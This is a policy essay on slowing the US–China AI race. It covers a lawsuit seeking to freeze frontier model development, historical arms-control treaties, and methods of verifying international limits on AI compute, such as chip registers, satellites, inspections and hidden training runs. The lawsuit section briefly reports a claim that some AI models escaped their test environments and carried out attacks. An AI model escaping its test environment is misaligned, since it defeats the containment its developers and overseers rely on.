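Nine days after the election, four non-profit groups asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

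The groups rely on a state law against unfair business practices, arguing that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. They cite attacks by AI models that escaped their test environments and the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has put the odds at one in four that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they have lost money or property, which is probably why the groups also say they had to divert resources from other work.

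Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, but the court had not ruled by mid-November. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, seeking among other things to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

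A complete halt seems unlikely. A judge would have to stop the main work of several very large companies, largely to prevent future harm, even though Congress has not chosen to do so. The companies would appeal at once and would surely argue that the order helped China. An order requiring outside oversight is more plausible.

If the non-profits won, the order would limit the most dangerous work more directly than any shortage of power or money would. Companies could still build data centres to serve customers with existing models, though they would need fewer for training. Chinese developers could continue, but they would have fewer new American models to copy.

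### Which limits slow both countries

It matters where a limit applies. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 100 units of chips but only enough power to run 80, while China has 20 units of chips and plenty of power.

| Case | Running in the US | Running in China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 4 to 1 |
| US power supply falls by a quarter | 60 | 20 | 3 to 1 |
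| Both countries' chip supply falls by 40% | 60 | 12 | 5 to 1 |

The United States loses the same amount of capacity in the second and third cases, but its lead shrinks in the second and grows in the third. American grid delays, local bans and court orders fit the second case. A worldwide shortage of memory or packaging is closer to the third.

Of the four limits, only physical supply clearly slows both countries, and only through shortages of components. These shortages have some of the effect of an agreement, without requiring either government to trust the other or inspect anything. But both governments are trying to end the shortages by supporting new factories. The shortages affect ordinary services as well as frontier models, and a company short of chips might well turn customers away so that it can keep training its largest model.

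Finance slows both countries to a lesser extent. Alibaba and Tencent also have shareholders, and if investors worldwide decided that AI would not be profitable, Chinese technology shares would probably fall along with American ones. China's state telecom companies and banks could keep investing for longer. A slump in America could even help China slightly, because fewer American orders would leave more memory chips and other parts for Chinese companies where export controls allow the sale.

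The federal government has already started helping builders get around local obstacles. In June the Bureau of Land Management approved the first AI data centre on public land by amending an existing right of way, without a new environmental review or a public comment period. Groetzinger (2026), writing for a conservation group, argues in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* that the shortcut could end up hurting the industry. Supporters of construction want the government to go further, and Overcash (2026) argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoria. An attempt to do so would end up in court, but the administration seems more likely to fight local bans than to accept them.

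The US government is less likely to bail out companies, at least the largest ones. They have plenty of cash, the White House's AI adviser ruled out a bailout in 2025, and the incoming Democratic Congress would be reluctant to spend public money on data centres that voters had just rejected. The government could still help indirectly, by buying computing services for the armed forces or lending money for power stations. Beijing would probably intervene sooner, because the state owns the telecom companies and the main banks.

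A financial slump would therefore probably cut American construction more than Chinese construction, but China would not necessarily take the lead. If the four American companies halved their spending to about $365 billion, they would still spend almost twice the $193 billion that Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend in 2027.

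## What past arms races show about stopping this one

Power shortages, local bans and a loss of investor confidence would slow the US and China unequally, so a government that wants to slow down without falling behind needs its rival to accept a limit too. Rivals have sometimes agreed to limit weapons. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles, so fewer were voluntary.

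### When rivals accept limits

The literature on arms control points to five conditions that make a limit easier to agree and to keep:

- The rivals are roughly equal, so neither has to give up a large lead or accept lasting inferiority.
- Both fear where an unlimited race would end, whether in war or in ruinous expense.
- The limit covers things that outsiders can count and can tell apart from what remains legal.
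- A small violation brings little advantage.
- A country that discovers a violation has the means and the time to respond.

Scholars disagree about whether rivals must also want similar things to reach an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think hostile aims matter less, because a country that would detect cheating at once doesn't need to trust its rival.

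Their model connects the last three conditions. One country promises not to arm and receives concessions in return. If it cheats, it pays a cost *k* in each period and has a probability λ of acquiring the new weapons, which would be worth G to it. The other country has a probability τ of catching it before then. The most that the deal can offer for good behaviour is S, which the cheat loses if it is caught or if it succeeds and reveals its new weapons. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the deal holds if

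[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − *k*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 60, *k* is 0.5 and λ is 10%. The other country then needs at least a 50% chance of catching a cheat in each period. If the weapons take longer to build, so that λ is only 5%, a 21% chance is enough. If λ stays at 10% but the weapons are worth only half as much, a 17% chance is enough.

Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they can also expose military secrets. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 and still obstructed inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. Washington was trying to overthrow him, and inspectors in his palaces could have learned how to reach him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal fails when the inspections one side needs would endanger the other.

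Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply this idea to 24 military technologies. They ask how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and economies use each technology. Long-range missiles of the 1970s were easy to distinguish from civilian technology and had few uses, so they were good candidates for a treaty. Technologies that look the same in military and civilian use and are widely used, such as drones and cyber weapons, fall into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control.

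### The Anglo-German naval race

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and better armed that older ships lost most of their value. Britain had far more older ships than Germany, so the new design gave Germany a chance to catch up. In 1908 Germany passed a law raising construction to four large warships a year, and in 1909 Britain ordered eight.

Lord Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in February 1912 to look for a way to end the naval race. Germany would slow its shipbuilding only if Britain promised to stay neutral if Germany found itself at war. Britain offered only a promise not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany. The talks failed, and Germany passed a law adding three battleships. Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, then proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start building a large warship, but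 Germany turned it down.

Britain and Germany failed to agree on limiting their battleships because Berlin wanted a political concession that London thought would leave France exposed. Verification was not the obstacle, since each navy could count the other's ships. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone needs to work out how to enforce it.

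The Anglo-German naval race eased without a formal agreement. Germany feared the French and Russian armies, and its 1913 army law added more than 100,000 men. German construction fell to two or three large ships a year. In early 1913 the navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, said he could accept a ratio of about 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) note that countries have sometimes shown such restraint without a formal agreement, though they call arms control the exception rather than the rule. When war came in 1914, Britain had about 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers and Germany had about 17.

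This case gives some support to those who want America to outbuild China. Britain kept its lead until its rival turned to other priorities, and Beijing already emphasizes using AI more than building the largest models. But the total military spending of the two European alliances kept rising, as Richardson's figures showed, because Germany shifted spending from its navy to its army. A company that loses control of a frontier model could also harm its own country, a danger that British battleships did not pose to Britain.

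### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began planning new battle fleets. None could easily afford them, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its government budget on its navy. When a conference opened in Washington in November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, many of them unfinished.

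Five countries signed the treaty in February 1922. It limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships:

| Country | Limit in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

With a few exceptions, the five agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years. They also accepted a limit of 35,000 tons on any new capital ship. Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but its government settled for 60%, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to fortify new bases in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers had read Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew how low a ratio Japan would accept.

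The treaty had no inspections, but battleships were hard to hide because each took years to build in an open yard. The British Admiralty thought "there can be no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships and the size of their guns. Small violations could escape notice, and some Japanese cruisers were about 10% over the weight limit, but an extra thousand tons would not decide a war.

Coe and Vaynman explain that limits on armies and air forces were much harder to verify. Factories could switch from building airliners to building bombers, so checking a limit would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections because they might have revealed how few weapons it had in stock, a shortage its naval minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

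Competition also moved to ships that the treaty limited less strictly. Each cruiser could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry eight-inch guns, but the treaty didn't limit how many a country could build. The main navies raced to build cruisers of exactly that size, and talks in Geneva in 1927 failed to end this race. The London treaty of 1930 capped these heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

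Japanese officers increasingly resented the unequal ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. The treaty had still held down spending on the largest warships for more than a decade. Japan had accepted a lower limit because a richer rival could have left it even further behind, but it rejected that limit once its politics changed.

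### From SALT I to the end of New START

In the 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested military missiles with the same boosters, from the same sites. So when the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it asked for inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its military missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this separation made a treaty possible. Coe and Vaynman give more credit to better satellites. The two explanations complement each other, because even clear satellite photographs are of limited use if banned missiles look like permitted space rockets.

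Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in May 1972. One of them, the interim agreement known as SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines, at most | 710 | 950 |

The United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union because it had more bombers and better technology, so parity meant a rough balance between two different forces. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

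The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, with 100 interceptors at each, and a later protocol cut this to one site. If one side could stop most incoming missiles, the other would have a reason to build more. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters pursued disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time. Two governments can therefore want the same limit for different reasons. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

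SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count. Both countries put several warheads on single missiles, and the American strategic arsenal grew from roughly 5,700 warheads in 1972 to more than 9,000 by the end of the decade.

Later treaties needed inspectors. In talks on medium-range missiles in the 1980s, Washington first demanded access "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was banned without revealing the design of other missiles. Vaynman thinks both sides took the risk partly because each was unsure about the other's politics. Gorbachev was new, and Soviet advisers wondered whether the Iran–Contra scandal and a Republican defeat in the 1986 midterm elections would change American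 policy.

The last treaty in this line, New START, took effect in 2011. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 18 inspections a year. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes how the Biden administration extended it for five years without conditions. Russia then suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

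New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to its main limits while the US and Russia negotiated (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). His administration wanted a new agreement that included China. In May, Trump said Xi Jinping had given "a very positive response" to a proposal for "denuclearization", but China's account of their meeting did not mention nuclear arms control (Davenport, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, 2026).

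On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no limits on arsenals. China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives this gap as a reason for China's reluctance. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. An omission in one speech is weak evidence of a new policy, however.

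New START ended because relations between Washington and Moscow had collapsed and Washington no longer wanted a limit that left China out, not because warheads had become impossible to count. China's position matters for AI because China is the weaker party in AI as well as in nuclear weapons, and so far it has refused to accept limits that would keep it behind.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

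The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders thought them of little military use. Three years later it joined Britain, the Soviet Union and others in signing a convention that banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The convention took effect in 1975. It provided for no inspections, and a country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

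The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that employed some 30,000 people at its height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, and in a trust dilemma that belief alone can be enough to make a country cheat.

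The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a small stock of a pathogen can quickly be grown into a large one. Counting equipment therefore revealed little about whether a country was making weapons, and even a small violation could matter. From 1995, negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the failure to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, and adds that the nature of the technology made those disputes harder to settle.

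A right to inspect may not be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, but nobody has carried one out.

### How AI infrastructure compares

| Case | Rough parity | Shared fear | Countable | Small cheating pays little | Time to respond | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-German talks, 1912 | No | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes | No treaty |
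| Washington treaty, 1922 | US and Britain | Of the cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted 14 years |
| SALT I and ABM, 1972 | Yes, overall | Of nuclear war | Launchers, not warheads | Yes | Yes | Launchers capped, warheads grew |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Unclear | Weak | No | No | Doubtful | Large secret violation |
| AI infrastructure, 2026 | No | Partial | Large sites, not their use | Uncertain | Uncertain | No agreement |

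Like battleships, the largest data centres are few, expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan described American sites approaching a gigawatt of power, with hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A single chip is much easier to hide, and it gives off no radiation for a detector to find. But a secret cluster large enough to train a frontier model would need power, cooling and a great many chips from a few suppliers.

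It is harder to judge what happens inside the building, since the same cluster can serve customers or an army. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in their dead zone because a country would have to reveal the inner workings of its systems to show that they were harmless. But their argument is about AI systems and algorithms more than hardware, and their data leave out components such as microprocessors, which no arms control treaty has limited. They acknowledge that countries have had little to gain from limiting such technologies, so the absence of treaties is not good evidence that a limit on chips would fail.

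Data centres bring in revenue, which creates a problem that none of the four cases had. Battleships and missiles only cost money, so both governments saved by building fewer. If cheating earns 0.5 in each period instead of costing 0.5, the chance of detection required by the inequality above rises from 50% to 61%. If the agreement is also worth less because it stops each country from building something useful, S might fall from 10 to 7, and the required chance of detection would rise to 92%. Limiting only the most dangerous training runs would sacrifice much less revenue than limiting all data centres, so the agreement would need less monitoring to hold.

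Private ownership makes the AI race harder to stop, but it may also make inspections less dangerous. In 1922 governments could cancel warships they had ordered themselves. Washington would now have to stop companies from spending their own money, much of it already under contract. Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and a treaty would have to restrain both. But Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous in a country with a free press where civilian firms own the sites. American data centres fit that description better than Chinese ones. The companies would still worry about theft of their models, much as drug companies worried about their secrets during the biological weapons talks. Both governments might also fear that inspectors would help the other side plan sabotage.

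The American lead makes a simple freeze unattractive to Beijing. An estimate cited by David Feith of the Hudson Institute puts Huawei's output of AI computing power in 2026 at only 1–2% of America's. Japan came to resent a treaty that limited its battleship tonnage to 60% of America's. China would more easily accept an equal limit for both countries, but at first only the United States would have to give anything up. A ceiling on the size of any one training run might be a workable compromise. It would apply to both countries without requiring them to have equal computing power, just as the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship applied to every navy in the treaty without requiring equal fleets.

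Any limit would also push competition elsewhere, as earlier limits on battleships and missile launchers did. If AI software improves as fast as Sytsma's study assumes, training a given model would take only a quarter as many chips after one year. A treaty that counted only chips would therefore have to tighten its limits regularly.

### Whether the comparison helps

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that governments disagree about its dangers. AI has also had no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, which showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do.

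Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can also learn from failures. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. One of the reviewed studies concludes that China would be unlikely to accept an AI proposal that locked in an American lead. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it is little evidence that an AI treaty would work.

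Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty, the best verification system in wide use has had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors did fail. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, draws "qualified optimism" from this, at least for AI development that needs a great deal of compute. The record is encouraging about what inspectors can do once governments let them in, but it is weaker evidence that Washington and Beijing would do so.

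Others think an agreement would be harmful even if it were possible. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI could greatly increase a state's power. If that power is decisive and one side cheats successfully, the other may be unable to respond adequately. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how countries use AI instead of what they build, but admit that a victim could then respond only after the damage was done.

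The Washington treaty fits AI infrastructure best of the four cases. The largest training sites, like battleships, are slow to build, and each country can count the other's without much help from its rival. The treaty also shows that unequal powers can accept a limit if the weaker one gets something in return. China could get relaxed export controls, as Japan got the promise about Pacific bases. The biological weapons ban is a better guide to rules about what a company does inside a data centre, because in both cases a visitor cannot tell legal from illegal work by looking at the equipment.

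The Washington treaty also gave its members more time to respond to a withdrawal than an AI agreement might. After Japan announced that it was leaving, the others had two years before the limits ended, and the battleship *Yamato* did not enter service until December 1941. If a country left an AI agreement while its data centres were still running, it could begin a forbidden training run almost immediately.

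## Checking compliance with a limit on computing power

A limit on AI infrastructure could apply to the number of chips in a country, the electrical power of each site, the pace of new construction or the size of any single training run. The choice largely determines how hard the limit would be to check. Foreign governments can watch a building site by satellite, but they can't see what the chips inside are doing.

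### What an agreement could limit

A cap on power per site is probably the easiest limit to check, because a large data centre needs grid connections and cooling equipment that show up in satellite images. But power is a crude measure of computing capacity, since newer chips do more work with the same electricity. A limit on new construction would be almost as easy to check, but it would leave existing capacity in place and so favour the United States, which has more of it.

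A cap on chips would limit capacity more directly. Because chips differ in speed, an agreement would have to count them in a common unit, usually the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. Inspectors would need to know how many chips exist and how many each site contains.

A cap on the size of a training run most directly targets the danger that worries people, and it would still let companies serve as many customers as they liked. It is also the hardest limit to check, because compliance depends on how the chips are used. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them cap training runs, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long runs of these sizes would take, assuming that each H100 achieves 40% of its full speed and uses about one kilowatt.

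| Size of run (operations) | 1,000 H100s (1 MW) | 10,000 H100s (10 MW) | 100,000 H100s (100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A ceiling of 10²⁷ operations would affect only the owners of very large clusters. To enforce a ceiling of 10²⁴, inspectors would have to watch anyone who could run 1,000 chips for a month, including many ordinary companies.

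### Five ways of checking

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors have to confirm both that a country's declared uses of compute are accurate and within the rules, and that it has no large undeclared uses, at known sites or secret ones. The system is roughly as strong as its weakest check, because a government that wanted to cheat would choose the breach that inspectors were least likely to notice.

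| Method | What it can establish | How soon | Secrets at risk | Ready in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production records | How many chips exist and who received them | Before the chips are in use | Sales and customers | Records exist, but no shared register |
| Satellites and power data | Where large sites are | During construction | Few | Yes, for sites above about 10 MW |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | At the next visit | Site layout, possibly models | Nuclear methods exist, but no AI inspectorate |
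| Records from chips and sensors | What the chips ran | In principle, almost at once | Models, data and code | Mostly not |
| Staff and intelligence | Potentially any breach | Unpredictable | Depends on the questions | Yes, but reliability is unclear |

Chip production is unusually easy to monitor. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the advanced packaging. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. But Chinese factories also make AI chips for Huawei, so a complete register would require the Chinese government to open those factories' records.

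Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips on the register instead of every one. Suppose a country declares a million chips, and 10,000 of them are not where they should be. If inspectors choose 300 at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1,000 are missing, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling works only if each chip has an identity that is hard to fake, and it can't detect chips that were never registered.

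Satellites can photograph a country's data centres without its permission. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records can confirm that a site uses a lot of power, but not what it uses the power for. The site could be a cryptocurrency mine, for example. Officials have identified 137 of these in the United States alone, some as large as 500 megawatts.

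This kind of outside observation is of limited use for checking compliance with rules about computing, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. One state can see roughly how much another is building, but it cannot reliably learn what the other is computing without that state's cooperation.

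Inspectors could count chips, check seals and review camera footage. At nuclear plants, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also compare the building with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses the agency's tools one by one as a guide for AI. Data centres already have security cameras, so parts of such a system would be simple to set up. But inspectors would be close to models worth billions of dollars, and no international body has the right to enter the data centres.

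Records from the chips themselves would be more informative. Many processors have security features that could let them sign a record of the model, code and data they used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes this as the most direct view of a chip's work, but says current versions probably have serious flaws. Researchers and companies found 55 weaknesses in comparable Intel and AMD technology in 2024. Manufacturers can't repair most hardware flaws after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

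Separate devices could avoid some of these problems, because technicians could attach them to existing machines. Some would measure power use, and others would copy a sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors could compare the readings with what the company had declared. They could also rerun short, randomly chosen parts of a training run on a computer that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. The inspectors would control that computer, but the developer would control what information left the room, which in principle would be only a pass or a fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this, running confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

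Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across scattered sites, so their estimate is fairly cautious about the technology. It is much less certain that governments will make the effort, and five years may be too long if the next few are decisive.

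At present, AI companies' staff could report a breach of the limit. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If 287 people knew about a breach and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 18% if 20 people knew. But employees don't decide independently, and a government that punished informants would make all of them less likely to speak. The number of people who need to know about a breach may also fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

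### Whether a government could hide a frontier training run

Companies rarely publish the size of their largest training runs any more. This example uses a run of 10²⁷ operations completed in 100 days, which is probably no larger than the biggest runs of 2026.

At 40% of full speed, the run would need about 290,000 H100s and 290 megawatts. Nvidia's newer GB200 systems do about 2.5 times as much work per chip, and a rack of 72 chips uses around 120 kilowatts. With them, the run would need about 116,000 chips in 1,600 racks, and a little under 200 megawatts before cooling. At the rack prices given earlier, the equipment would cost between $2.4 billion and $6.4 billion.

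A site of that size would be about 20 times as large as the smallest that satellites reliably detect. Observers would probably notice it during construction, many months before the run could finish. Someone would also have to explain the purchase of more than 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might hide a cluster equal to between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. The run would take 290 days on the largest of these clusters and eight years on the smallest.

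A secret site is therefore a fairly small threat to a ceiling of 10²⁷ but a serious one to a ceiling of 10²⁵, which 10,000 hidden H100s could exceed in a month. In principle, the two strictest proposals would catch more of the dangerous work, but they would be much harder to enforce against a government determined to cheat.

Known sites are the greater problem at the higher ceiling. A data centre with a gigawatt of GB200s could complete the same run in about three weeks. A tenth of its chips could complete it in about six months while the rest served customers. Satellite images would show nothing unusual in either case, so even an agreement with a high ceiling needs some way to monitor what happens inside data centres.

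### Chips that nobody has declared

Critics of a chip limit point to the chips that governments have already lost track of. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million belong to unspecified owners in China, and 3.36 million to small companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Epoch AI often knows who owns a chip but not where it is. The sites it has identified hold only 15% of the total, although it looked only for the largest ones.

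Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. It is reassuring only if the chips are widely scattered, because a million H100s in one place could complete the example run in a month. But a single government would first have to gather the chips, then power and cool them without anyone noticing.

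The problem of hidden chips should shrink with time. If inspectors track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Alphabet expects to use its servers for about six years, and other chips age at a similar rate, so an undeclared stock would gradually wear out or become outdated. The risk would be greatest in the first few years, so an agreement could start with a wide margin for error and narrow it as the old chips go out of use.

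After that, smuggling would be a smaller concern for an agreement than it is for American export controls, because both governments would have promised to account for their chips and a missing shipment would itself be a breach. Under export controls, Chinese companies do not have to tell Washington what they own.

### Training across many sites, or alongside ordinary work

Developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres. This weakens any check that relies on finding a single enormous building, and it would make a cap on power per site nearly useless as a limit on training. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that rules will have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

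Spreading a training run across many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs. Production records and random checks would still reveal that tens of thousands were missing. More sites also mean more suppliers, electricity contracts and staff who might report something suspicious. The possibility of scattered training is therefore a good argument for tracking chips and protecting informants, but a weaker one against agreements in general.

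It is harder to tell training from everyday use. Patterns in a cluster's power use can sometimes show whether it is developing a model or answering customers, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, these patterns are too coarse to enforce a detailed rule. Reinforcement learning blurs the difference further, because a model spends much of its time during this training generating answers, as it would for customers.

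Inspectors could instead add up all the work a site has declared and compare it with what the chips could have done. Their sensors would need to be quite accurate, especially at the largest sites. Over 100 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100s can do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so a 10% margin of error would leave up to 3.5 × 10²⁵ unexplained. That is far below a limit of 10²⁷ but more than three times a limit of 10²⁵. At a gigawatt site full of GB200s, the unexplained part could reach 5 × 10²⁶ in the same period, which is half of the higher limit.

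Some proposals would restrict the speed of the links between chips. Training a large model depends heavily on fast links, while serving customers depends on them less, so inspectors could approve a site for serving customers by examining its equipment. This would expose far fewer secrets than recording every task. But slower links would delay some of the site's everyday work, and companies could no longer move chips between training and serving customers as demand changed.

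### Better algorithms and a limit that ages

As algorithms improve, the compute needed for a dangerous model would eventually be too little for inspectors to detect, even if both governments kept to the limit at every site they had declared.

How soon this happens depends on the rate of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two effects multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.9 a year. Sytsma's study of economic advantage used a faster rate, a factor of four a year. The table applies both rates to the example run, which initially needs 290,000 H100s for 100 days.

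| Efficiency gain per year | Chips needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 153,000 | 80,000 | 42,000 | About 5 years |
| 4 times | 73,000 | 18,000 | 4,500 | About 2½ years |

Small experiments may understate progress at the frontier, because many improvements help large runs more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. This pattern would help inspectors a little, because a small secret cluster would benefit less from new methods than a large open one.

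Progress may have sped up sharply in 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a 60% chance would score 0.51.

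In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability given to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by 17% a year afterwards. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, cutting the loss by 10% takes about eight times the compute, so even a modest fall can represent a great deal of progress.

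OpenAI could have achieved this with better algorithms, more compute or both, but a compute limit would restrain only the compute. OpenAI's chart plots the models by date. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute, which would help to separate the two factors. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong commenter gw thinks OpenAI probably fixed problems that had held back its pretraining for two years, then applied its accumulated research and spare compute all at once. If so, much of the jump is a one-off. But a METR researcher quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

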